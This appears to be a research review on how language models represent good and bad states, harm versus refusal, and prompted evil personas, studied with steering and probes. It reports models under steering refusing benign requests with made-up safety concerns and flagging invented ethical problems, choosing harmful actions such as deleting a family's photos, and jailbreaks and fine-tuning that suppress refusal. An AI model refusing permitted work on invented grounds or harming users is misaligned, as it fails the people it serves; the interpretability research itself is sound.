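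Berg and Kaiser found that a model would remove negative steering, but Tagliabue and colleagues, using a different kind, did not. Tagliabue and colleagues compare this difference to active and passive coping in animals. An animal that can't escape pain may stop trying, even when an exit opens, and the steered models' talk of worthlessness and failure fits that pattern. The difference may also come from the tools, steering strengths or models, but Tagliabue and colleagues tried several other designs, including an unexplained reset tool, and also tested OLMo-2-32B. None of these tests produced relief-seeking at the steering strength they used. "Bad" is therefore probably not a single quantity with a fixed effect on behavior.

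Steering may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The pain direction was active in conversations where users gaslit or insulted the model, but without steering the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials. Jhaveri and colleagues, however, found that Gemma broke rules after repeated rejection without any steering. The results are compatible because deleting a family's photographs is much more extreme than breaking a rule, and the models were different.

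The button task gives only half the evidence needed to tell whether good and bad states are mirror images, because it compares pain with sadness, fear and random directions but not with any pleasant state. An equally strong push towards joy might also make a model careless about the photographs. If so, the effect would have more to do with intensity than with bad states in particular.

### Where good ends and bad begins

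Treating good and bad as two sides assumes a neutral point between them, such as the zero point in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*. The paper uses three kinds of measure and reports that they agree more closely in larger models. In the first, models rate feelings such as happiness and calmness from 1 to 7. In the second, they compare past and future experiences, which gives each experience a "signed utility" that is positive for good and negative for bad. The third is behavior, such as ending a conversation early.

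Behavior is the most useful of these for locating zero, because leaving is a choice between an experience and its absence rather than between two experiences. The Center for AI Safety finds that models' scores correlate with their use of a stop button, but that correlation doesn't make zero a special point. If models stop steadily more often as scores fall from +2 to −2, any point on the scale could serve as zero. The zero point would mean more if stopping were rare and roughly constant above it and increased only below it. Unlike a steady slope, that pattern would also be a real difference between good and bad.

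The exact position of zero matters because many ordinary activities score close to it. On the Center for AI Safety's published scale, legal and compliance tasks score +0.13, handling nonsensical input −0.04, and writing bad news −0.12. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, five of the ten negative categories would become positive, including tedious tasks. The center's index of model happiness would also change, because it measures the share of experiences that aren't confidently negative. By this index, larger models are less happy than smaller ones from the same family.

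A language model's zero point between good and bad could depend on the question used to measure it, as it does for people. Economists and psychologists who measure life satisfaction from 0 to 10 also try to estimate where a life stops being good for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) puts the average estimate in the literature at 2.82, well below the middle of the scale. The estimates vary a lot, and people give higher answers when asked about a neutral level of wellbeing than when asked about whether life is worth living.

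The Center for AI Safety also has evidence that its measures share a common source. Its researchers optimized images so that models would prefer them to alternatives. Richard Ren, the lead author, summarized the process for Fortune (2026) as "what do you prefer, A or B". These images also raised the models' reports of their own wellbeing and made them less likely to stop a conversation. Reversing the process produced images that models strongly disliked. We would expect these results if one signed quantity lay behind all the measures, but also if there were two systems, since the optimization can raise positivity and lower negativity at the same time.

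### Good and bad at once

None of these experiments settles whether good and bad are one quantity or two, because none measures good and bad separately in a situation that clearly contains both. Even the asymmetric results would fit a single axis that is steeper on the bad side, has a ceiling on the good side, or combines several kinds of bad.

*AI Wellbeing* gives each situation a single score, though some situations are probably both good and bad. Writing good news scores +1.09 and writing bad news only −0.12, perhaps because the second task combines unhappy content with the satisfaction of helping. Providing therapy scores +0.75 and a user in crisis scores −1.34, but one conversation can easily involve both.

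Berg and Kaiser came closest to a direct test. They took descriptions written under positive steering and fed them back through the model with negative steering, so that the text made a zone sound pleasant while the hidden steering made it bad. The steering could reverse the model's choice. Good and bad therefore work against each other when a model chooses. This would happen if they shared one axis, but also if two separate systems represented them and the model subtracted one from the other at the end. The experiment measured only the choice, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

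The experiment would be more informative if researchers steered half the visits to one zone towards good and half towards bad, then compared that zone with one the model visited without steering. The model might choose the two zones about equally often whether it has one axis or two systems, so researchers could also ask it to rate separately what is good and what is bad in each zone. If the model has one axis and simply adds up its visits, its ratings should be much the same for both zones. If it has two systems, it should rate the mixed zone higher on both questions. Steering with separate directions for good and bad would test this better than steering with the single valence direction.

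Existing labeled text could be used for the mixed-input test described earlier. Öhman and Mohammad studied tweets that people had labeled for emotions and, separately, for overall valence. Of the tweets with both positive and negative emotion labels, 38.2% had an overall valence of "neutral or mixed", compared with 16.4% of the others. The dataset puts neutral and mixed tweets in the same category, but researchers could use the emotion labels to separate them and use the neutral tweets as the comparison. The study concerns human judgments rather than the inside of a model.

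## Is avoiding harm the low end of preference or a separate mechanism?

If language models have a separate negative system, harmful requests, such as for help with a scam, are a good place to look for it, because the Assistant usually refuses them as well as ranking them low. It may prefer writing a comic story to doing a tedious formatting job, but it will still do the formatting if asked.

A refusal is the end of a process, and most experiments measure only part of it. One of the tasks that Gemma-3-27B liked least in Gilg and colleagues' experiments asked which herbal supplements the user could falsely claim "reverse aging". Faced with this, a model may do four things:

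| What the model may do | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Recognize that the request is harmful | Ask whether it could cause harm, or look for the answer in the activations |
| Disprefer the task | Offer it alongside another task |
| Decide to refuse | Change activations before the reply and see whether the model still complies |
| Write the refusal | Count replies with phrases such as "Sorry" |

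Any of these can happen without the others. A model can recognize that a request is harmful and help anyway, or refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen program because the question sounds violent.

If refusal is the low end of a single preference axis, harm lowers a task's value the same way tedium does, and the model refuses any task whose value falls below some threshold. Making a harmless task unattractive enough should then cause a refusal, and making a harmful task attractive enough should prevent one. If harm avoidance is a separate mechanism, a harm detector triggers refusal regardless of the task's value. Changing that value should then not affect refusals, and activating the detector should cause refusals without changing how the model ranks tasks.

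The simplest single-axis account, in which models refuse the tasks they least prefer, looks doubtful. On the Center for AI Safety's wellbeing scale, writing low-grade text for search engines scored slightly below assisting deception or fraud, yet chatbots aren't known for refusing to write such text. But the scale measures how good or bad an interaction is for the model, which may differ from how strongly the model prefers a task.

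Refusals can also make preferences harder to measure. When Gilg ran the choice experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the model refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests that these refusals probably distorted the fitted utilities, since a refusal doesn't show which of two tasks the model likes better. The probe predicted utilities on safety topics better when those topics were left out of the fitting.

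### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Researchers usually look for a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does this with 450 requests of each kind. But models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the result mixes harm with refusal. If **h** is what harm adds to the activations and **r** is what refusal adds,

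refused harmful − accepted harmless = **h** + **r**

The exceptions can separate the two:

refused harmful − accepted harmful = **r**

accepted harmful − accepted harmless = **h**

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such exceptions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that a model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions fell into at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that separate the instruction from the reply.

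At the end of the instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so a harmful request that it would accept was grouped with the harmless ones. The model seems to represent harm before it determines whether to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either to a harmless request could make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differ. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

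This is a clever test, but "No" is also a way to refuse. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly works by eliciting refusal words, which is shallower than declining to answer. The direction belongs mainly in the last row of the table above. It might also have made the request seem somewhat more harmful while pushing the model even harder towards the word "No", which would have hidden the first effect. Using the letters A and B as answers would avoid the problem.

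Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal without changing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed that representation. A classifier built on the harmfulness clusters in a Qwen2 model was right on 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to detect unsafe requests.

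So recognizing harm and refusing are distinct inside these models. Zhao and colleagues never gave the models a choice of tasks, so we don't yet know whether dispreferring a harmful task is distinct from both. Their fine-tuned models would be well suited to testing this. If a model that had learned to accept harmful instructions still chose almost any other task when offered one, its aversion to harm would have survived the fine-tuning that removed its refusals.

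### Nearly at right angles but still connected

Later studies found the same separation in other models, though the angle between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on where researchers measure them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The cosine between the two directions was 0.16 when harm was measured at the end of the instruction and refusal at a later point. When both were measured at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, but the two sets of examples overlapped so much that a high value was almost guaranteed. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49.

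A refusal direction taken from the activations just before the reply will also tend to have a low cosine with directions for the content of the request, whatever causes the refusal. In all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, activations at that point varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request itself, which leaves little room to represent the request's content.

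Directions at right angles can still be cause and effect. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The paper examines why models refuse harmful requests in English but often answer them in languages such as Hindi or Tamil. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 in the middle of the network, so failure to recognize harm was not the main reason. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in any layer.

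When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction in a single pass made refusal words more likely for a couple of layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. The model therefore seems to build up a refusal over many tokens. The refusal direction, taken from the end of the process, barely worked for steering.

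This is good evidence that the model detects harm separately and uses the result in a later decision. The evidence comes from one reasoning model, though, and models that answer immediately may work differently. Models also don't need this separation. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general capabilities.

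### What refusal depends on in four models

If refusal were the low end of a broad evaluation, it should respond to many kinds of consideration, not just harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested something close to this. He used everyday stories, fables and short ethical scenarios to find directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. He then took pairs of similar requests that a model judged differently, copied part of the activations from one request into the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's moral judgment and its refusal signal. The table shows each shift as a share of the shift produced by copying all the activations.

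| Model | Refusal, copying only harm | Refusal, copying the moral directions | Judgment, copying the moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 54% | about 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% | 79% |

In OLMo, copying more of the moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what the harm direction could produce alone. (The harm direction alone can have a slightly larger effect than the moral directions because much of it lies outside them.) OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly narrow harm detector, while Llama's seem to draw on almost everything its moral judgments do. Qwen is somewhere in between, with too few pairs to say more. GPT-OSS-20B seems to resemble OLMo, but the only evidence is a correlation.

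The contrast is only suggestive. With 42 pairs, a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo had a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo is also an odd model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. Still, removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of OLMo's moral judgments only from 75% to 73%, while Llama's fell from 75% to about 60%. Whether avoiding harm is a separate mechanism may vary between language models.

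Moral judgment differs from preference, though. A model can judge that writing a dull report is morally fine and still prefer to write a story. In OLMo, about three-quarters of what drove the refusal signal lay outside the moral directions. Some of that could be a general evaluation of the task, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't measure the models' preferences.

### Pushing Gemma's preferences down and up

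Gilg and colleagues fitted a preference vector to Gemma's choices between tasks and found that it also affects refusals. They steered Gemma in the negative direction along this vector at every token while it answered single requests. Its compliance fell from 100% to 70% on benign requests and from 100% to 35% on sensitive ones, and it justified these refusals with made-up safety concerns.

Pushing the vector up made the model less cautious about harmful requests and about ethical problems in the texts it was given.

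This is roughly what the single-axis account predicts. Lowering the value of a harmless task produced a refusal, even though the task hadn't changed. The punishment vector from Han and colleagues' emoji maze, a general direction for bad outcomes, also made models refuse more. But not every bad state makes models more careful, since pain steering led models to choose harmful buttons.

The upper end fits the account less well. Strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma assert its own preferences and turn down work as beneath it. On a scale from 1 to 10, its stated willingness ranged from 0 at the negative end to 12 at the positive end. Refusals occurred at both ends, for opposite reasons. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that their vector is not the refusal direction found in earlier research, since steering along a refusal direction should produce refusals at only one end.

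That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence from the upper end is thin. There are only a few example conversations, and Gilg and colleagues say only that they found "at least one instance" of a refusal of this kind. The steering also covered every token, so it may have raised how highly the model rates itself as well as the task. A model that rates its own talents very highly could refuse an ordinary request as unworthy of them even if it has a single scale of value. Steering only the tokens of the request would show whether the disdainful refusals depend on this.

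When Gemma chose between two harmless tasks, steering one of them upward barely made Gemma more likely to choose it. We would expect this if the vector mainly carried a warning that harmless tasks don't trigger. But steering upward in open-ended conversations made the model boastful, and removing a warning that isn't there shouldn't do that. This suggests that the vector also has a positive side, though the conversations used a different layer and steered more tokens.

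When Gemma was given two tasks to choose between, steering almost completely determined its choice, but the refusal rate stayed close to normal. A model that has two options can avoid one by choosing the other. It has to refuse only if the unattractive task is the only option or if both are unacceptable to it.

### Ethical problems that aren't there

The most informative experiment concerns ethical flagging, in which a model points out an ethical problem that the user didn't ask about. Gilg and colleagues wrote nine long scenarios in which a routine business request contained an ethical issue. In one, a chief financial officer was drafting an email to tip off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each scenario also had a benign version, in which a routine passage replaced the troubling one.

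Without steering, Gemma never flagged the benign twins. When the researchers steered it down along the preference vector on the routine passage alone, it reported an ethical problem in 49% of trials (about 22 of 45, from nine scenarios with five trials each). When they instead steered on a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the same prompt, it reported one in 2% of trials (about 1 of 45).

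The effect of negative steering seems to need both a low value and something that a reader could plausibly object to, such as an email to a friend about company business. If the steering just made Gemma suspicious, it shouldn't matter much which passage the researchers steered, and if the vector simply meant "this is harmful", steering the neutral passage should have worked as well. But there were few scenarios, and another language model judged the replies.

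An invented concern can arise in two ways. Steering may change Gemma's recognition of harm, so that it represents the passage as harmful and reports this. Or steering may leave that recognition unchanged and only shift Gemma's preferences toward declining. The model would then produce the kind of reason the Assistant usually gives when it declines something, much as people sometimes make up an excuse to turn down an invitation.

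Researchers could start by asking the steered model whether the passage could cause harm, with A and B as the answers. But an unwilling model might also answer dishonestly or carelessly, so they should look at the harmfulness direction in later layers as well.

### The preference vector and the harmfulness direction

Gilg and colleagues call Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction "a natural comparison" for the preference vector, but they don't report the cosine similarity between the two.

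There is indirect evidence that avoiding harm differs from low preference. Leaving the main collection of harmful requests out of the fitting barely changed the preference vector, and the vector predicts preferences among harmless tasks on topics it wasn't fitted to. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories. Read at the end of the user's message, the preference vector also separated harmful requests from benign ones less well than a probe that used only a text encoder's summary of the request.

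Even a modest overlap could matter for steering. Let **p** be the preference vector and **h** the harmfulness direction, both of length 1 and both from the same layer, with a cosine of *c*. Then

**p** = *c***h** + √(1 − *c*²) **q**

where **q** is the part of the preference vector at right angles to harmfulness. If *c* were −0.4, pushing the model down by 10 units of **p** would add 4 units of harmfulness. The invented safety concerns could come entirely from those 4 units, although the harmfulness direction would make up only 16% of the preference vector by squared length.

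The cosine alone therefore wouldn't settle the question, and steering along **q** would be more useful. If Gemma still refused benign requests and invented ethical problems, low preference would be enough to cause that behavior. If it only became reluctant, or chose other tasks without mentioning safety, the ethical concerns probably came from the overlap with harmfulness. The experiment would need a random direction of the same length as a control, and a check that **q** still controls Gemma's choices.

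A negative cosine is likely in any case, because the Assistant dislikes harmful tasks. Post-training may also have taught the models several ways to avoid harm. If developers reward a model for refusing scams, it may learn to detect, dislike and refuse them together, and the three will then be correlated even if they use different mechanisms. In OLMo, the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart from before post-training. In Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found that post-training improved preference prediction most on safety-related topics, mathematics and coding.

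### Detecting harm separately but valuing it on a shared scale

These results fit a middle position, in which a model detects harm separately and then takes it into account in a general evaluation of the task:

value = attraction − *k* × harm

Here *k* is the weight given to harm, and the model refuses if the value is below a threshold. Suppose *k* is 1 and the threshold is −2. A comic story with an attraction of 5 and no harm has a value of 5. A cleverly written scam might have an attraction of 3 and a harm of 6, which gives it a value of −3, so the model refuses. If researchers push the story's value down by 8, it also falls to −3 and the model refuses it, although its harm is still zero.

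The separate detector explains why Zhao and colleagues, and Kompella and Mahajan, could find harm represented separately from refusal and still cause refusals by adding the harm representation. The shared value explains why a vector fitted to choices between mostly harmless tasks affects refusals and ethical flags. It also explains how harm and tedium can both make a task rank low even though the model represents them differently.

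The simple form of the middle position has trouble explaining why models write search-engine text that they seem to dislike. Harm may need a second route that leads straight to refusal, even when the model would otherwise favor the task. OLMo's narrow dependence on harm suggests such a route, while Llama's refusals seem to come from a broader evaluation. Nobody has measured the harmfulness direction, the preference vector and refusals together in one model, so the middle position still rests partly on findings from different models that may not belong together.

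One experiment could refute the view that avoiding harm is the low end of preference. Researchers would take pairs of harmless tasks that Gemma chooses about equally often and add the harmfulness direction to one task in each pair. If detected harm feeds into a shared evaluation, that task's score on the preference vector should fall in later layers and Gemma should choose the other task. If Gemma refused the altered task when it was presented alone but still chose it half the time in pairs, detected harm would be causing refusal without lowering preference, and harm avoidance would be a separate mechanism. The researchers would have to count refusals separately from choices in the pairs, because choosing a task and then refusing to do it doesn't show that the model dislikes the task less.

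A successful result would not rule out a second route. To look for one, researchers could add harmfulness to a single task while holding its preference score at the original level. If the model still refused, that would be only weak evidence of a direct route, because removing the preference vector barely changes Gemma's choices and other directions could still carry the lower value. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to hold several of those directions fixed at once.

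## Does a prompted evil persona reverse the Assistant's preference axis?

Harm makes Gemma-3-27B less likely to prefer a task when it answers as the Assistant, but more likely when it plays Damien Kross, the sadist who leans towards the deepfake scam over the comic story. One paragraph in the prompt causes this reversal. The 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* suggests why so little text might be enough.

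Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The essay claims that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. One of its explanations treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number. ChatGPT, for example, might be polite (+0.8), racist (−0.7) and deceitful (−0.2). The traits are complicated concepts that take a lot of information to specify, but each sign takes only one bit.

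If each trait takes 50 bits to describe, plus one bit for its sign, a character with 20 traits takes 20 × 51 = 1,020 bits to describe from scratch. If a model already has the character, describing the opposite takes only 20 more bits, or one bit if all the signs change together.

The essay relies on arguments about fiction and on anecdotes about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, not on measurements inside a model. But a model could reuse what it has for preferences too. If it already has a scale for how attractive a task is, it could play a sadist by changing which tasks score high on that scale, without building a second one.

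### Three ways to prefer a scam

Suppose the story scores +4 on the preference vector and the scam scores −4 when Gemma is the Assistant, and the Assistant chooses whichever task scores higher. As Kross, Gemma chooses the scam. This could happen in three ways.

With *swapped scores*, the axis represents "good to the current persona", and Gemma still picks the option with the higher score. With *reversed choice*, the axis keeps the meaning it has for the Assistant, so the scam still scores −4, and Kross picks it because its score is low. With a *separate axis*, Kross's choices depend on a different direction, and scores on the Assistant's axis don't affect them.

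| Explanation | Story's score under Kross | Scam's score under Kross | If researchers add 10 to the story's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped scores | −4 | +4 | Kross switches to the story (6 against 4) |
| Reversed choice | +4 | −4 | Kross keeps the scam, more firmly than before (−4 against 14) |
| Separate axis | Unchanged, or close to 0 | Unchanged, or close to 0 | Nothing changes |

An evil persona might choose the tasks that score low on the Assistant's preference axis, or it might use a separate axis. Reading the scores can't always distinguish these cases, because the scores may stay the same in both. Steering can distinguish them. Pushing a task's score up should make the persona less likely to choose the task if its choices are reversed, and should have no effect if it uses a separate axis. A mixture is also possible, where only part of a task's score follows the persona.

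### A reversal in one model, at one token

Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. They gave Gemma each request with a complete, compliant reply presented as Gemma's own, and read the preference score at the end of the reply. They did the same with the text-encoder probe, their check on how much the words alone could explain. The table gives the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the harmless ones.

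| Probe | As the Assistant | As Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

In Gemma, the difference in scores between harmful and harmless tasks changes sign under Kross, as it should if the scores swap. But it is only about a quarter of the +4.52 that a full swap would produce.

The text encoder's score also moved towards harm, by 2.22 points compared with 5.67 for the preference vector, but it didn't cross zero. The two probes therefore differ partly in degree. The encoder's score can also cross zero. When the prompt tells the model to lie, the encoder probe's ranking of true and false statements reverses.

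A persona prompt alone doesn't cause the reversal. Gilg and colleagues also tested a prompt for Aura, a character who believes she has subjective experience but doesn't enjoy cruelty. That prompt only narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks.

A more serious limit is that the gap reverses cleanly in only one of the four combinations of model and position. In Gemma, at the end of the user's message and before any reply, the gap narrows under Kross but harmful tasks still score lower. The researchers fitted Gemma's probe at this position. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrows at both positions without reversing.

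Gemma may not have fully adopted the persona before it replies. By the end of a harmful reply, the text shows "Kross" going along with the request, which makes it clearer that Kross is speaking. Alternatively, the score at that point may reflect how well the reply fits Kross rather than how much he wanted to do the task.

A lying persona reversed the scores more cleanly. As the Assistant, Gemma scores true statements about 1.9 standard deviations above false ones. When the prompt described a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations above true ones, measured at the end of the user's message. If the scores follow bell curves, a random false statement would then outscore a random true one about 90% of the time. The two gaps are nearly equal and opposite, perhaps because a claim has one obvious opposite, its denial, while a request for a birthday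 speech has no particular cruel counterpart.

Qwen's truth scores moved less than Gemma's. On political statements, however, Qwen's scores reversed between a Democratic and a Republican persona, while Gemma responded unevenly to the two prompts. The reversals are inconsistent across topics and models, which is hard to explain if the persona sets a single sign for everything.

### Kross is not the Assistant's opposite

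Gilg and colleagues repeated the choice experiment with the Kross prompt and fitted new utilities for the same 6,000 tasks. Kross's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, whereas fully reversed preferences would give a correlation of −1.

As one would expect, one of his least favourite tasks is describing the feeling of accomplishment after completing something difficult. But two of his three favourites involve replying to earnest messages, one about standing up for what we believe in and the other about investing in renewable energy. He is prompted to twist tasks towards harm whenever he can, so these may appeal to him because a free-form reply leaves room for malice.

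The weak correlation could also arise if only one of the Assistant's tastes changes sign. In the last section, a task's value was its attraction minus some weight times its harm. Let *a* be attraction and *h* be harm, and suppose that playing Kross changes the weight on harm from −1 to +1 and leaves everything else alone. The Assistant's value is then *a* − *h* and Kross's is *a* + *h*. If attraction and harm are unrelated,

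correlation = [var(*a*) − var(*h*)] / [var(*a*) + var(*h*)]

The same calculation made the PANAS scales look independent. It gives a correlation of −0.146 when the variance of attraction is about three-quarters that of harm. The model is too simple, because Kross also dislikes harmless constructive work that the Assistant doesn't mind. Still, a character's ranking can have a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's even if the character doesn't reverse most of the tastes behind it.

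Gemma would need some way to set whether harm counts for or against a task. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a direction that might do this. The paper's persona vectors, built to study deception and sycophancy, vary mainly along a direction that cleanly separates harmless characters from harmful ones. Nobody has shown that such a direction changes how a model values tasks.

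Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the Assistant's preference vector predicts Kross's utilities from Gemma's activations while Gemma plays him. If the vector still tracked the Assistant's evaluations, the correlation should have been about −0.13, which is the −0.146 correlation between the two characters' utilities, weakened slightly by the probe's errors. The measured correlation was +0.243, so the vector follows Kross to some extent, even though the researchers fitted it to a character with mildly opposed preferences.

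The probe predicts Kross's preferences only weakly. Its correlation of 0.243 with his utilities accounts for about 6% of their variation. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the probe would put two random tasks in Kross's order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 83% for the Assistant's order.

Even the sign of the correlation may be fragile. In Gilg's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the Assistant's probe predicted the same character's utilities with a correlation of −0.16. That experiment used 2,500 tasks and a probe from a neighbouring layer and token. A robust result should hold despite these differences, which look small.

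The earlier report also found that a probe fitted to Mortivex, a villain who enjoys chaos and manipulation, predicted Kross's utilities at 0.68. But a villain and a sadist probably like many of the same tasks, so a probe that had learned only Mortivex's tastes could also predict Kross's utilities well. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the two share an axis.

### Seven characters and their probes

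Kross is one of six characters in the newer study, along with a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura. Gilg and colleagues started with a larger set of prompts, grouped them by the preferences they produced, and picked characters from different groups. Kross was the only character in the larger set whose preferences ran against the Assistant's overall, so all of the study's evidence about inverted personas comes from him.

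They fitted a probe to each character and to the Assistant, then tested every probe on every other character, for 42 combinations. In all 42, the probe correlated positively with the second character's utilities and predicted them better than the first character's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44 and hardly changed between layers 25 and 53.

That would be very unlikely if the characters' axes were unrelated. But with the Assistant excluded, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.674 with the utilities of the character it was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. A large part of each score therefore stays the same when the character changes. For example, if we apply the mathematician's probe while Gemma plays the strategist, we should expect its predictions to match the mathematician's preferences better than the strategist's.

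The part that doesn't change isn't specific to the Assistant. On one view, which people in the field illustrate with a monster called a Shoggoth, all of a model's characters are masks that a single underlying agent wears. If that agent had the Assistant's preferences, the predictions of probes for other characters should lean towards those preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this by controlling for the two characters involved, and the remaining predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's.

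Some probes transfer across personas much better than others. The slacker's probe predicts his own preferences most accurately and everyone else's least accurately, while the contrarian's does the reverse. This is probably because the slacker wants short, easy tasks, so a probe can predict his choices from length and ease as purely descriptive features, whereas the contrarian wants whatever other people wouldn't pick, which rules out that shortcut.

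Training the probe on several characters also helps. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for an unseen character rose from 0.49 when the tasks came from one character to 0.71 when they came from four. A probe trained on four characters can't rely on features specific to one of them. So the characters seem to have something in common, and a probe trained on the Assistant alone captures only part of it.

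### A cosine of 0.09

The seven preference vectors barely align. The average cosine similarity between pairs is 0.09, and the highest, between the strategist's and the mathematician's, is 0.31. This appears to favor separate axes.

Gilg and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because different sets of weights can read the same feature. Scores can agree closely even when the directions don't, as Lu and colleagues found for the valence-assent axis in Qwen2.5-14B. What matters for prediction is how strongly the scores correlate. For weights **w**₁ and **w**₂ this is

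correlation of scores = **w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ × **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of activations varies together. The ordinary cosine is the same formula with Σ left out, as if all the activations were unrelated and equally variable.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for how the data vary, predicts how well a truth probe fitted to one dataset will work on another. Gilg and colleagues report the ordinary cosine for the persona vectors and rely on the transfer results to show that the personas share a representation. That is reasonable, but different features that happen to occur together can also produce similar scores, so neither the cosine nor the transfer results prove that the personas use one direction.

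Gilg and colleagues also tested the preference vector on 20 persona prompts, along with the second and third directions they had found by removing it and refitting. The second direction predicted the characters' utilities almost as well as the preference vector, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third direction's correlation was about 0.50 for characters with positive tastes, but only 0.16 for prompts that explicitly invert the model's usual preferences.

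Scores along the third direction seem to stay partly fixed when the character changes, while another direction in the same layer follows the character better. Swapped and fixed scores can evidently coexist in one model. Probes fitted after the first removal did badly on unfamiliar topics, so if one of them, the second direction, still follows characters this well, following characters is weaker evidence of a general preference axis than it seemed.

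Gilg and colleagues have become more cautious about how far personas share a preference representation. In an earlier abstract, still on the website of MATS, the research programme where they did the work, they called the representation "largely shared across personas". In the newer one, they claim only that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas they tested. The newer wording is closer to what a correlation of 0.243 can support.

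### Pushing Kross up the Assistant's axis

Steering gives a much clearer result than prediction. Gilg and colleagues repeated their main steering experiment with each of the six characters, using the Assistant's vector and the same 150 pairs of tasks. On average across the characters, pushing one task up and the other down moved the share of answers that chose a given task from about 5% at one extreme to about 95% at the other. The smallest swing for any character was 81 percentage points.

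Of the three explanations, only swapped scores correctly predicts the swing for Kross. Reversed choice predicts a swing in the opposite direction, and a strictly separate axis predicts no swing.

Pushing up one of two harmless tasks along the vector barely changes the Assistant's choice. This could be because the tasks are already near a ceiling on value, or because the vector mainly represents harm. Kross helps to separate these explanations because he finds harmless tasks disgusting, so there should be plenty of room to raise their value. When the researchers pushed one up, he chose it more than 70% of the time. A ceiling explains this result more easily than a vector that mainly represents harm, but the vector could still represent whatever the current character objects to.

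The steering can't show that the vector represents value. A reader of Gilg's earlier report suggested that it might mark whatever is "likely to be the focus of the next part" of the text. Gilg replied that the probe scores each task by itself, in a prompt that offers no choice, so it can't be comparing two options. That is a fair answer about how the probe was fitted, but the steering takes place in prompts that do offer a choice. Strong steering there could simply mark which task comes next, and this would work equally well for the Assistant and for a sadistic persona.

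The effects of steering on open-ended questions are harder to explain with a pointer, because there is no task to point to. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma open-ended questions while it played Kross, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were without being told which were steered. On questions that invited self-reflection, upward steering raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1. Downward steering made Gemma sound like the Assistant again. When Gemma answered as the Assistant, the rating stayed at about 1 at every steering strength, so the vector doesn't simply mean "evil". Upward steering also seemed to make the contrarian persona more contrarian.

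If the axis represents "good to the current persona", steering upward along it should make Kross value his own cruel way of life more. The result fits that prediction, but it would also fit if steering simply weakened Gemma's resistance to playing him. Asked as Kross what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused the role and talked about empathy and growth, while the steered model praised "a perfectly timed misfortune".

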